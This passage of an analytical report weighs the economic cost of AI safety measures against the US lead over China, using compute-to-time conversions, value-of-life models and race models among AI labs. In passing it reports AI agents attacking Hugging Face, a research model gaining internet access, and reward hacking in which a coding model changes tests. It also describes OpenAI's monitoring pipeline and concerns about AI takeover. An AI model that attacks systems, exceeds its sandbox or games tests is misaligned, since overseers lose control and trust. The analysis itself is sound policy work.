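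Tighter restrictions could also change how Chinese companies work. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that the shortage of chips and good data had led some laboratories to distil Claude instead of building their own infrastructure, so chip controls may have encouraged the copying that Anthropic wants to stop. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. The reported reasons were fear of the White House and the view that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard for ByteDance to pull ahead.

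## What safety costs in money, computing power and time

Whether safety measures could cause the United States to lose its lead depends on the size of the safety tax, which is the capability or speed that companies lose by taking those measures. A company can incur this tax in four ways: by spending money on staff, tests and paperwork, by moving compute from capability research to safety work, by holding back a finished model for testing, or by stopping training altogether.

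The money, computing power and time spent on safety reduce the lead at very different rates. An extra $25 million makes little difference to a company that spends billions on computing, but halting training for two weeks can set it back by up to two weeks, however rich it is.

### What safety laws cost

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has estimated how much safety laws would reduce the American advantage. He looks mainly at California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest AI companies to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so.

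Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar tests, and Alexander guesses that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries, so he assumes they would spend $25 million. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would be at most a thousandth of that. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested multiplying his figure by ten, to 1 percent. He adds perhaps another 1 percent for the rules that safety campaigners want next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If an American company could train a model 10 times as large as China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times as large under these laws (10 ÷ 1.02).

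The inputs to Alexander's estimate are mostly guesses, and the training cost looks too high. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $12 billion a year for all its models. Alexander's $25 million is 0.2 percent of that annual figure, or 2 percent after the tenfold mark-up. Doubling his whole estimate to 4 percent would still leave the American model 9.6 times as large as the Chinese one.

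A more serious weakness is that he counts delay as part of the cost of training. If a law holds up a training run for a month, the company loses a month whether the run costs $1 billion or $50 billion.

Critics of these laws do not always produce higher figures. AEI, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues that supporters of safety laws play down the cost of compliance. It used leading language models to estimate the work the RAISE Act would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about one full-time employee. For a California privacy rule, AEI got estimates of 400 to 580 hours, while the official estimate was 120. Even if the highest RAISE estimate is five times too low, the law would take about 14,000 hours, or seven employees. At $300 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, far less than Alexander allowed. A language model's guess is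 weak evidence, and hours of paperwork leave out the compute for testing and any delay.

The burden is small partly because lawmakers removed the expensive requirements. SB 53 leaves out many requirements of an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, including yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen. SB 53's additional duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York will begin to enforce its law in January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that fines cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $1 million every 16 minutes.

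Alexander worries more about rules for AI users. As he describes it, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires any institution that uses AI in decisions such as hiring to check every year whether the system discriminates. A rule like this hardly affects the cost of training a frontier model, but it could discourage small businesses from adopting one.

### Turning lost compute into lost months

By the IFP conversion used for the American lead, each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months. If a company gives up a share *s* of its compute, it keeps 1 − *s*, and it falls back by

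months lost = 3.25 × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)).

The time lost depends on the logarithm of compute, so each halving loses another 3.25 months. Giving up three-quarters of the compute is two halvings and loses 6.5 months. Alexander's own conversion, which equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, gives larger losses.

| Share of compute given up | Time lost, IFP's conversion | Time lost, Alexander's conversion |
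|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 days | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 15 days | 17 to 33 days |
| 25% | 1.3 months | 1.5 to 3 months |
| One-third | 1.9 months | 2.1 to 4.2 months |
| 50% | 3.25 months | 3.6 to 7.2 months |

The company loses this time only once. If it permanently moves a quarter of its compute to safety, it will always have three-quarters of the compute it would otherwise have had for other work. Because its compute keeps growing, this sets it back 1.3 months. A year later it is still 1.3 months behind where it would have been, and it would fall further behind only if it moved a larger share to safety.

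How much safety research slows a company down depends on how much compute it takes from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes a company that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. In this model, doubling safety research with compute taken from capability research cuts capability research by a tenth and sets the company back 15 days. Taking the compute from customers instead doesn't slow the frontier.

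However, taking compute from customers also reduces revenue. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from customers who cost it $2.4 billion to serve, and it had more demand than it could meet. Moving 5 percent of its total compute from paying customers to safety would have cost about $3 billion in revenue at that average ratio of revenue to serving cost, or somewhat less if it turned away the least profitable customers first. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has $131 billion on hand, so it could afford the loss.

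Gan compares taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research, based on how much service customers lose. Cutting research also hurts customers, because it delays better models and the compute that research would eventually free up. But once capability research uses more than about 64 percent of compute, cutting it hurts customers less than cutting their service directly, because the same cut then causes less delay. Anthropic's share may be above that level. At least 66 percent of its compute goes to training, research and internal use, though this total includes safety work. Gan measures the loss to customers, so a government that cares mainly about the technological lead could still prefer to take compute from them.

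### When the loss keeps growing

Giving up compute can delay a company more if AI does much of its research. The company can then run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments, and its slower progress leaves it with weaker AI researchers later. OpenAI has moved some way towards having AI do much of its research. In August, its research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to Fortune (2026).

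Gan describes the speed of research as

speed = research productivity of the current model × √(research compute).

Halving research compute therefore reduces research speed to 1/√2, or 71 percent, of what it would have been. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses almost the same relationship, estimating that a company with 3.5 times a rival's compute does research about 1.9 times as fast.

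In this model, a permanent cut in research compute causes a delay that grows over time. If total compute stayed fixed, halving research compute would make progress take 41 percent longer, so 18 months of progress would take more than 25 months. Gan instead assumes that total compute doubles every six months, which limits the delay. A result due after 6 months then arrives 2 months late, one due after 12 months arrives 3.3 months late, and one due after 18 months arrives 4.1 months late. The delay can never exceed six months, because compute doubles in that time and replaces what the company gave up.

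Still, a month's delay means a larger gap in capability when research is faster. By the end of Gan's scenario, better models make research with the same compute ten times as fast as at the start, so a company four months behind has much more to catch up on than it would have had at the start.

A larger reallocation could use up the whole lead. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping capability research at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway loop of AI self-improvement, by a year. In their invented example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research before the cap. The 3.25-month formula gives a delay of only 6.8 months for cutting that share to 15 percent. The formula probably fits 2026 better than their estimate does, since the loop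 doesn't yet seem able to sustain itself, but it could badly understate the delay from the same cut a few years later. Larsen and Dean want the delay, and think even a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over.

### What companies spend on safety

Little is publicly known about how much AI companies spend on safety. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that it spent a total of $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27 percent of this went on serving paying customers. The rest includes safety research, but the published breakdown doesn't list it separately. Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

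Pledges to spend on safety are easier to find than accounts of actual spending. Gan recalls that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping superhuman AI under control. The pledge did not grow with the company's compute. If that compute has increased fourfold every year, 20 percent of the 2023 total was only about 0.3 percent of the total three years later. Bengio and colleagues, whom Gan also cites, wanted companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. If that meant a third of research compute, a company would lose just under two months by the formula.

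The best figure for an actual safety measure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI now monitors its most capable models whenever they use tools in training and testing. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

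OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed to run the monitored models. If the same overhead applied to all of OpenAI's work, monitoring would use a sixth of the company's compute and, by the formula, delay it by 26 days. The actual figures are lower because much of its compute goes to work that doesn't need this monitoring.

Counting safety staff would not solve the problem, because AI agents do a growing part of the research. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish regular accounts of how they use their compute, checked by an independent auditor. Information about Chinese laboratories is scarcer still, which makes it hard to estimate how safety affects the lead. If companies in both countries gave up the same share of their compute, the gap would not change under the formula.

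### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give a better idea of what halting work costs. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or use the internet. It resumed some of this work fairly quickly, but a significant number of tasks involving its next model, Astra, were still on hold in mid-August.

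OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it planned to release. Fortune reports that the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

| What OpenAI stopped | How long | Whether it has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, by 18 August | Yes |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Yes |
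| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days in September | Yes, on 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No end date | Not by 18 November |

OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), and training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models the company was holding back and said that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

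Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks during the summer. Its October filing also disclosed that the company had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Parrack estimates that OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release. The two training pauses with known lengths add up to 25 days, about a seventh of a six-month lead. The pauses may have delayed research by less than 25 days because smaller training runs continued, or by more because the biggest run was on hold and other work was slow to resume.

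A two-week pause could cost an AI company hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic spent at least $33 million a day on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If a company with the same costs left all of that compute idle for two weeks, it would waste about $460 million, 18 times what Alexander allowed for a year of testing. A real pause would waste less because the company could use many of the chips for something else.

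Testing therefore uses few resources compared with acting on a bad result. Alexander's estimate covers what the laws require, but most of the delay in 2026 came from what companies did after they found their models were dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. The company expanded its testing and slowed the model's development, as its safety policy required.

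Parrack argues that a steadier pace might not slow the United States down, because it could prevent such setbacks. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that slower development would have prevented the incidents. Better securing the test environments might have prevented them without slowing frontier development, though it would have taken engineering time.

### Safety work that also improves capability

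Some safety work makes models more useful. OpenAI now trains its models harder against reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what people wanted. A coding model that changes the test instead of fixing the program is untrustworthy and also leaves the program broken.

Security can also protect the lead. Parrack argues that the American lead is of little use if China can steal the models or copy the research behind them, and that the leading companies are not on course to keep out a foreign government. Alexander notes that SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft. The chip-tracking rules that safety campaigners want would also make smuggling harder. Ending smuggling that adds 10 percent to Chinese compute would win back about two weeks of the lead, several times the three days that Alexander's 2 percent would lose. Alexander adds that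 modest rules now could prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher ones, and concludes that it is too early to know whether safety regulation slows America or speeds it up relative to China.

But monitoring doesn't make a model more capable, and neither does refusing to help someone build a weapon. Companies have a commercial reason to do safety work that improves their products, so a law matters most for the work that doesn't pay for itself.

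When safety research does improve capability, it also brings dangerous capabilities closer. Gan finds that this makes it harder to choose in advance how to divide compute, because nobody knows how much the research will speed up frontier progress. This overlap would also make figures for safety spending harder to trust, since a company could count work that mainly improves its products as safety research.

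## How much safety is worth paying for

The fifth premise of the argument against slowing down is that losing the lead would be worse than the risks that safety removes. To assess it, we can first ask how much safety a country would want if it had no rival. Economists have answered this by putting growth, deaths and delay on a single scale, but their answers vary enormously with their assumptions. Some assumptions imply that a one-in-three chance of human extinction is worth accepting for rapid growth, while others imply that a country should spend nearly a sixth of its GDP to reduce a 1 percent chance of extinction.

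### Trading growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, five times the usual rate, but might kill everyone. A planner decides how many years to run it. After *T* years, consumption per person has multiplied by e^(*gT*), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−*δT*), where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction.

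The planner measures how well off a person is in a given year by their utility, which depends on consumption *c*:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*), or *ū* + ln *c* if *γ* is 1.

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant *ū* makes being alive better than being dead. The important input is *γ*, which sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, another dollar is worth half as much as before if *γ* is 1 (log utility), a quarter if *γ* is 2, and an eighth if *γ* is 3.

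Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

*g* > *δ* × *v*(*c*),

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 a person, so *v* is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. The planner stops when *v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*.

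With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, that happens when *v* reaches 10.

| *γ* | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, *g*/*δ* is only 5. Since *v* is already 6, the planner never switches the AI on, whichever value of *γ* is right.

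The results differ so much because utility has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. If *γ* is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, utility is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so extra wealth can add at most 1, while extinction takes away 6. Log utility has no ceiling, so enough extra wealth can make up for almost any risk.

In a second version of the model, the risk comes only once, when people start using the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

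| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter far more than wealth once *γ* is 2 or more, because extra years of life don't lose their value in this model the way extra dollars do. Jones assumes that AI might halve the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. At his discount rate, this makes the future worth a third more, which would justify a 25 percent risk (1 − 1/1.33) even without any extra growth.

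harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts people's measured *γ* at around 1.5. The blogger also shows that the result for longer lives depends on how much a larger population is worth. Different ways of valuing population growth give acceptable risks from 8 to 52 percent. Jones's planner can't make the AI safer first, and treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people would consider extinction much worse, and would accept less risk.

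### What a lower risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US government agencies value preventing one expected death at about $10 million, a figure economists call the value of a statistical life. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 per person a year, which Jones rounds to about 5 percent of GDP.

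This is the value of removing the whole risk, but spending may remove only part of it. In Jones's full model, people give up consumption during a dangerous period to improve their chance of living through it. The remaining risk is

*δ*(*x*) = *δ*₀ × (1 − *φ* + *φ* × e^(−*αx*)),

where *δ*₀ is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove, *x* is spending and *α* is how effective the spending is. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent, the dangerous period lasts ten years, and money can remove half the risk. Spending equal to a full year's GDP would remove half of that half.

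In the baseline, optimal spending on safety is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove a fifth of the risk instead of half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk instead of half | 7.2% |
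| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values, drawing the risk from a range of 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs, even though no run gave any weight to future generations. In a third of runs, optimal spending was zero because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

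These figures look too high by Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to count the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If the cost of all ten years is counted, optimal spending is zero in the baseline and 15.8 percent when the risk is 10 percent. In a rough recalculation, optimal spending remains above zero in only about one run in six, or in about half if the risk could be as high as 10 percent. A risk of that size is plausible. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

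The result also depends on how effective the first dollars spent on safety are. Jones's baseline makes the pessimistic assumption that spending a full year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, removes only a quarter of the total risk. Actual safety measures cost much less. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, lowering everyone's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points is worth $340 billion. A two-week pause that left $460 million worth of a leading company's compute idle would be worth the expense if it lowered everyone's risk of death by one in seven million.

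Value-of-life reasoning supports cheap safety measures even if they reduce risk very little, but it does not establish that the United States should spend 1 percent of GDP on safety, because nobody has measured how much risk that spending would remove. One percent of GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than half of what American companies spent on AI in 2025.

Jones compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by cutting back on economic activity to avoid the disease. If the risk from AI is at least as large, he argues, similar spending may be worthwhile. But he admits that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. People could also see others dying of Covid and protect themselves by staying at home. By contrast, AI safety protects everyone whether or not they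 pay for it, and nobody can yet see how well it works. The comparison shows that Americans will give up a lot of income to avoid a danger they can see, but they may not do the same for one that experts only predict.

### How long to wait

A country can also accept a delay in exchange for safety. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In the model, each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster reveals that the new technology is harmful, some industries that switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

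In their example, there is at first a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful, and if it is, a disaster comes after 20 years on average. The chance that it is harmful falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points.

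Faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly here because the potential damage grows as fast as the technology improves. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of that value. This conclusion holds only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster.

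Firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax risky uses, or keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it looked safe. The argument applies more directly to the use of AI than to the speed of frontier development. It assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how many industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that some early use would be worthwhile if people learned from it.

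The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers much shorter delays. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, a launch raises life expectancy when

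(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 percent. This compares launching now with never launching. If waiting makes AI safer, a much lower risk can be worth waiting for.

People with 40 years left have roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. Ignoring discounting, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percent of its current level. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year cuts the risk by 5 points, which raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a 10 percent gain. After about nine years the risk is 20 percent. Another year would raise the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, a 2.5 percent gain, so further waiting isn't worthwhile.

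Bostrom's fuller models add discounting, risk aversion, and better lives after a successful launch, but the best delay is still usually less than ten years. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he would often develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This fits Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little. It doesn't fit Amodei's proposal to slow development itself, unless current models are already similar enough to the dangerous ones for researchers to learn from them.

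Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people alive today also care whether humanity has a future, that some outcomes could be worse than death, and that ordinary medical research might also lengthen lives. Bostrom replied that he was exploring one moral view and did not endorse it all things considered. An earlier timing model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher risks.

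The best delay is decades in Acemoglu and Lensman's model but months or years in Bostrom's, mainly because Bostrom assumes that AI will save lives. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the only loss from waiting is output. In Bostrom's, about 170,000 people who might have lived for centuries die every day. The same assumption raised the acceptable risk in Jones's model from 5 to 29 percent, so whether AI will soon cure ageing matters more than any estimate of its effect on GDP. There is no evidence yet that it will. Even if it could, delaying frontier AI by a year might not delay cures by a year, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials, as Bostrom notes.

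### Adding a rival

None of these calculations includes a second country, though Bostrom warns that a pause could shift the work to "less cooperative states". Suppose either the United States or China will be first to build AGI, and the American government values a safe American AGI at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. The table defines the other quantities and gives each an invented value.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
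|---|---|---|
| *r* | Chance of catastrophe if America races and is first | 10% |
| *d* | How much caution lowers that chance | 4 points |
| *q* | How much caution raises the chance that China is first | 10 points |
| *F* | Chance that a cautious America is still first | 80% |
| *W* | Expected worth to America of China being first | 0.68 |

Caution changes the outcome in two ways. If America is still first, the chance of catastrophe is lower by *d*. With probability *q*, caution costs America first place, and it gets an outcome worth *W* instead of one worth 1 − *r*. If China would have been first anyway, American caution makes no difference. Caution is therefore worthwhile when

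*F* × *d* > *q* × (1 − *r* − *W*).

The left side is the risk that caution removes. The right side is the added chance of a Chinese AGI times the extra loss it would bring. This is the inequality for the whole argument, *p* × *C* > *q* × *L*, with the harm from a catastrophe set to 1. This form makes it clearer that American caution removes risk only if America builds AGI first, and that *L* is only the difference between two risky outcomes.

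In the example, *W* is 0.68 because a Chinese AGI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and, if it doesn't, leaves a world worth 80 percent as much to America (0.85 × 0.8). Caution removes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points of risk. The added chance of a Chinese AGI lowers the expected value to America by 10 × (0.90 − 0.68) = 2.2 points, so caution is worthwhile. If caution raised the chance of a Chinese AGI by 20 points instead of 10, it would remove 2.8 points of risk, but the added chance of a Chinese AGI would lower the expected value by 4.4 points, so America should race.

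How much added risk of losing the race is acceptable depends heavily on how bad a world led by China would be for America.

| Worth of a safe world led by China | Largest acceptable rise in the chance that China is first |
|---|---|
| 95% of one led by America | 27 points |
| 80% | 14 points |
| 50% | 7 points |
| Nothing, as bad as extinction | 4 points |

The last row is closest to Bessent's claim that "nothing else would matter" if China won. Amodei worries that Chinese AGI could go wrong, and a higher chance of that makes losing worse and strengthens the case for speed. If the chance were 30 percent instead of 15, the limit in the second row would fall from 14 points to about 9.

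Data are mainly useful for estimating *q*, because they can help measure the lead and how many months of it a safety measure would use up. But *q* also depends on when AGI arrives and how China responds. No data settle *r*, *d* or the chance that a Chinese AGI would cause a catastrophe. The value of a world led by China is partly a moral judgement, so data cannot settle that either. Many Americans would put it well below 80 percent, while people in other countries might see less difference between a world led by China and one led by the United States.

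This uncertainty matters much less for safety measures that cause little delay than for deliberately slowing development. Testing or monitoring that cuts the risk of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points is worthwhile in every row of the table if it adds less than 0.08 points to the chance that China is first. A slowdown of several months could add far more than that, so it would have to cut the risk by much more to be worthwhile.

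## How competition among AI companies affects safety

A lead over China gives the United States time for safety only if American companies don't use up that time racing each other. Suppose one American company is two months ahead of a second and eight months ahead of every Chinese company. If it spends three months on extra precautions, it falls a month behind its American rival but still leads China by five months. The company may feel that it can't accept that delay, even though the United States would still be ahead. If the second company reasons the same way, neither will use the national lead to take extra precautions.

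### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that compete to build AGI first. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of winning, while safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of a catastrophe, which would hurt every firm regardless of which one caused it.

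One finding from economic models of AI is that when more firms share the same total resources, more of those resources go to speed and less to safety. A likely reason is that a firm's safety work makes AGI safer only if that firm builds it first, which is less likely the more rivals it has.

When the number of competing firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing to build AGI even though each expects to lose from it. For example, suppose AGI is worth 50 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent however many firms take part. A firm with no rivals expects 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5, so it builds AGI. With two equal firms, each expects 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 100 = −12.5. But a firm that drops out faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of gaining from AGI, so it expects −30. Both firms therefore race, although both would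 be better off if neither did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests that this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while investing billions in AI. It may also explain why they ask for regulation. A firm can profit from a rule that slows everyone, so it may call for common rules out of self-interest.

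In this model, if a single firm commits convincingly to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect.

Limiting compute is a less reliable way to make AGI safer. Firms with more resources always build AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they may also build it more safely because they can invest in both speed and safety. When there are many firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

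### Waiting for safety to catch up

Companies can also watch their rivals and respond to them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only while the more capable firm's capability exceeds the threshold. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls, by a smaller amount, with its rival's.

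Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profit by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and that the threshold rises at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10 percent a year. If both keep pace with the threshold, they grow by about 5 percent.

| Hazard above the threshold | Stable outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Both race | Racing adds 5 points of growth, more than the hazard takes away |
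| 5% to 10% a year | Both race or both pace | Each firm does best by matching the other |
| Above 10% a year | Both pace | Slowing to half speed gives up 10 points of growth, less than the hazard takes away, even if the rival races |

The middle row is the stag hunt, where both firms would rather pace but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. In the first row, the firms are content to race because they count only their own lost profits. A 4 percent yearly chance of disaster would horrify most people, but in this example it would not slow either firm. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to others.

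When firms do pace, their behavior depends on their position relative to the safety threshold and to each other. Two firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then advance at the rate it rises. If they are slightly above it, both pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, both race, because a long pause would sacrifice too much growth and their existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime. A firm that has fallen behind always races to catch up. The leader waits for it, sometimes after racing a little further, unless the threshold is so far behind that waiting isn't worthwhile. Pacing is therefore easier to start before companies have gone far beyond what they can make safe.

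Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. If rivals see a new model only when its developer releases it, a firm can secretly build up a lead before they respond. A firm that works at twice the agreed speed for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of hazards, firms keep to the agreed pace only if the delay between developing a model and releasing it is short enough. In the example above, with a hazard of 7.5 percent and future profits discounted at 15 percent a year, pacing can last with a delay of up to about six years, so the six weeks for which Anthropic kept Mythos Preview to itself would hardly matter. But if profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, the limit would be about seven and a half months.

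Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through evaluators who work inside the company. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposes would serve this purpose if rivals learned what the evaluators saw.

### Three laboratories and one common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much racing speeds up three laboratories going through a "takeoff period". This period begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three quantities change during it.

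- **Capability** grows as in his study of how companies divide their compute, at a speed that depends on the current model and the square root of research compute.
- **Safety knowledge** (*S*) grows by about 0.086 a month if a laboratory spends 5 percent of its compute on safety. This adds up even while capability research is paused.
- **Hazard** falls as safety knowledge grows:

hazard = (danger of having the current model + danger of training a stronger one) × e^(−*S*).

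A year of safety research raises *S* to about 1.03, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been. Without this learning, delay would only prolong the danger, and nobody in the model would choose it.

In a model with three laboratories, each chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future value of all three. If they survive, each keeps its own business, and one wins a prize for commercial leadership. Each month that a laboratory finishes ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of winning against that rival by about 1.08.

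Finishing a month earlier raises a laboratory's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, with 2.5 points coming from better odds of winning the prize and 0.25 from getting the money sooner. But the laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds to the industry, so it will accept a month's delay only if that lowers the industry's cumulative hazard (the sum of its monthly hazards) by at least 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 percentage points. A rule that slowed all three laboratories equally would not change their odds of winning. With all of the danger counted, a month's delay under that rule would be worthwhile if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.25 points.

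| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
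| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

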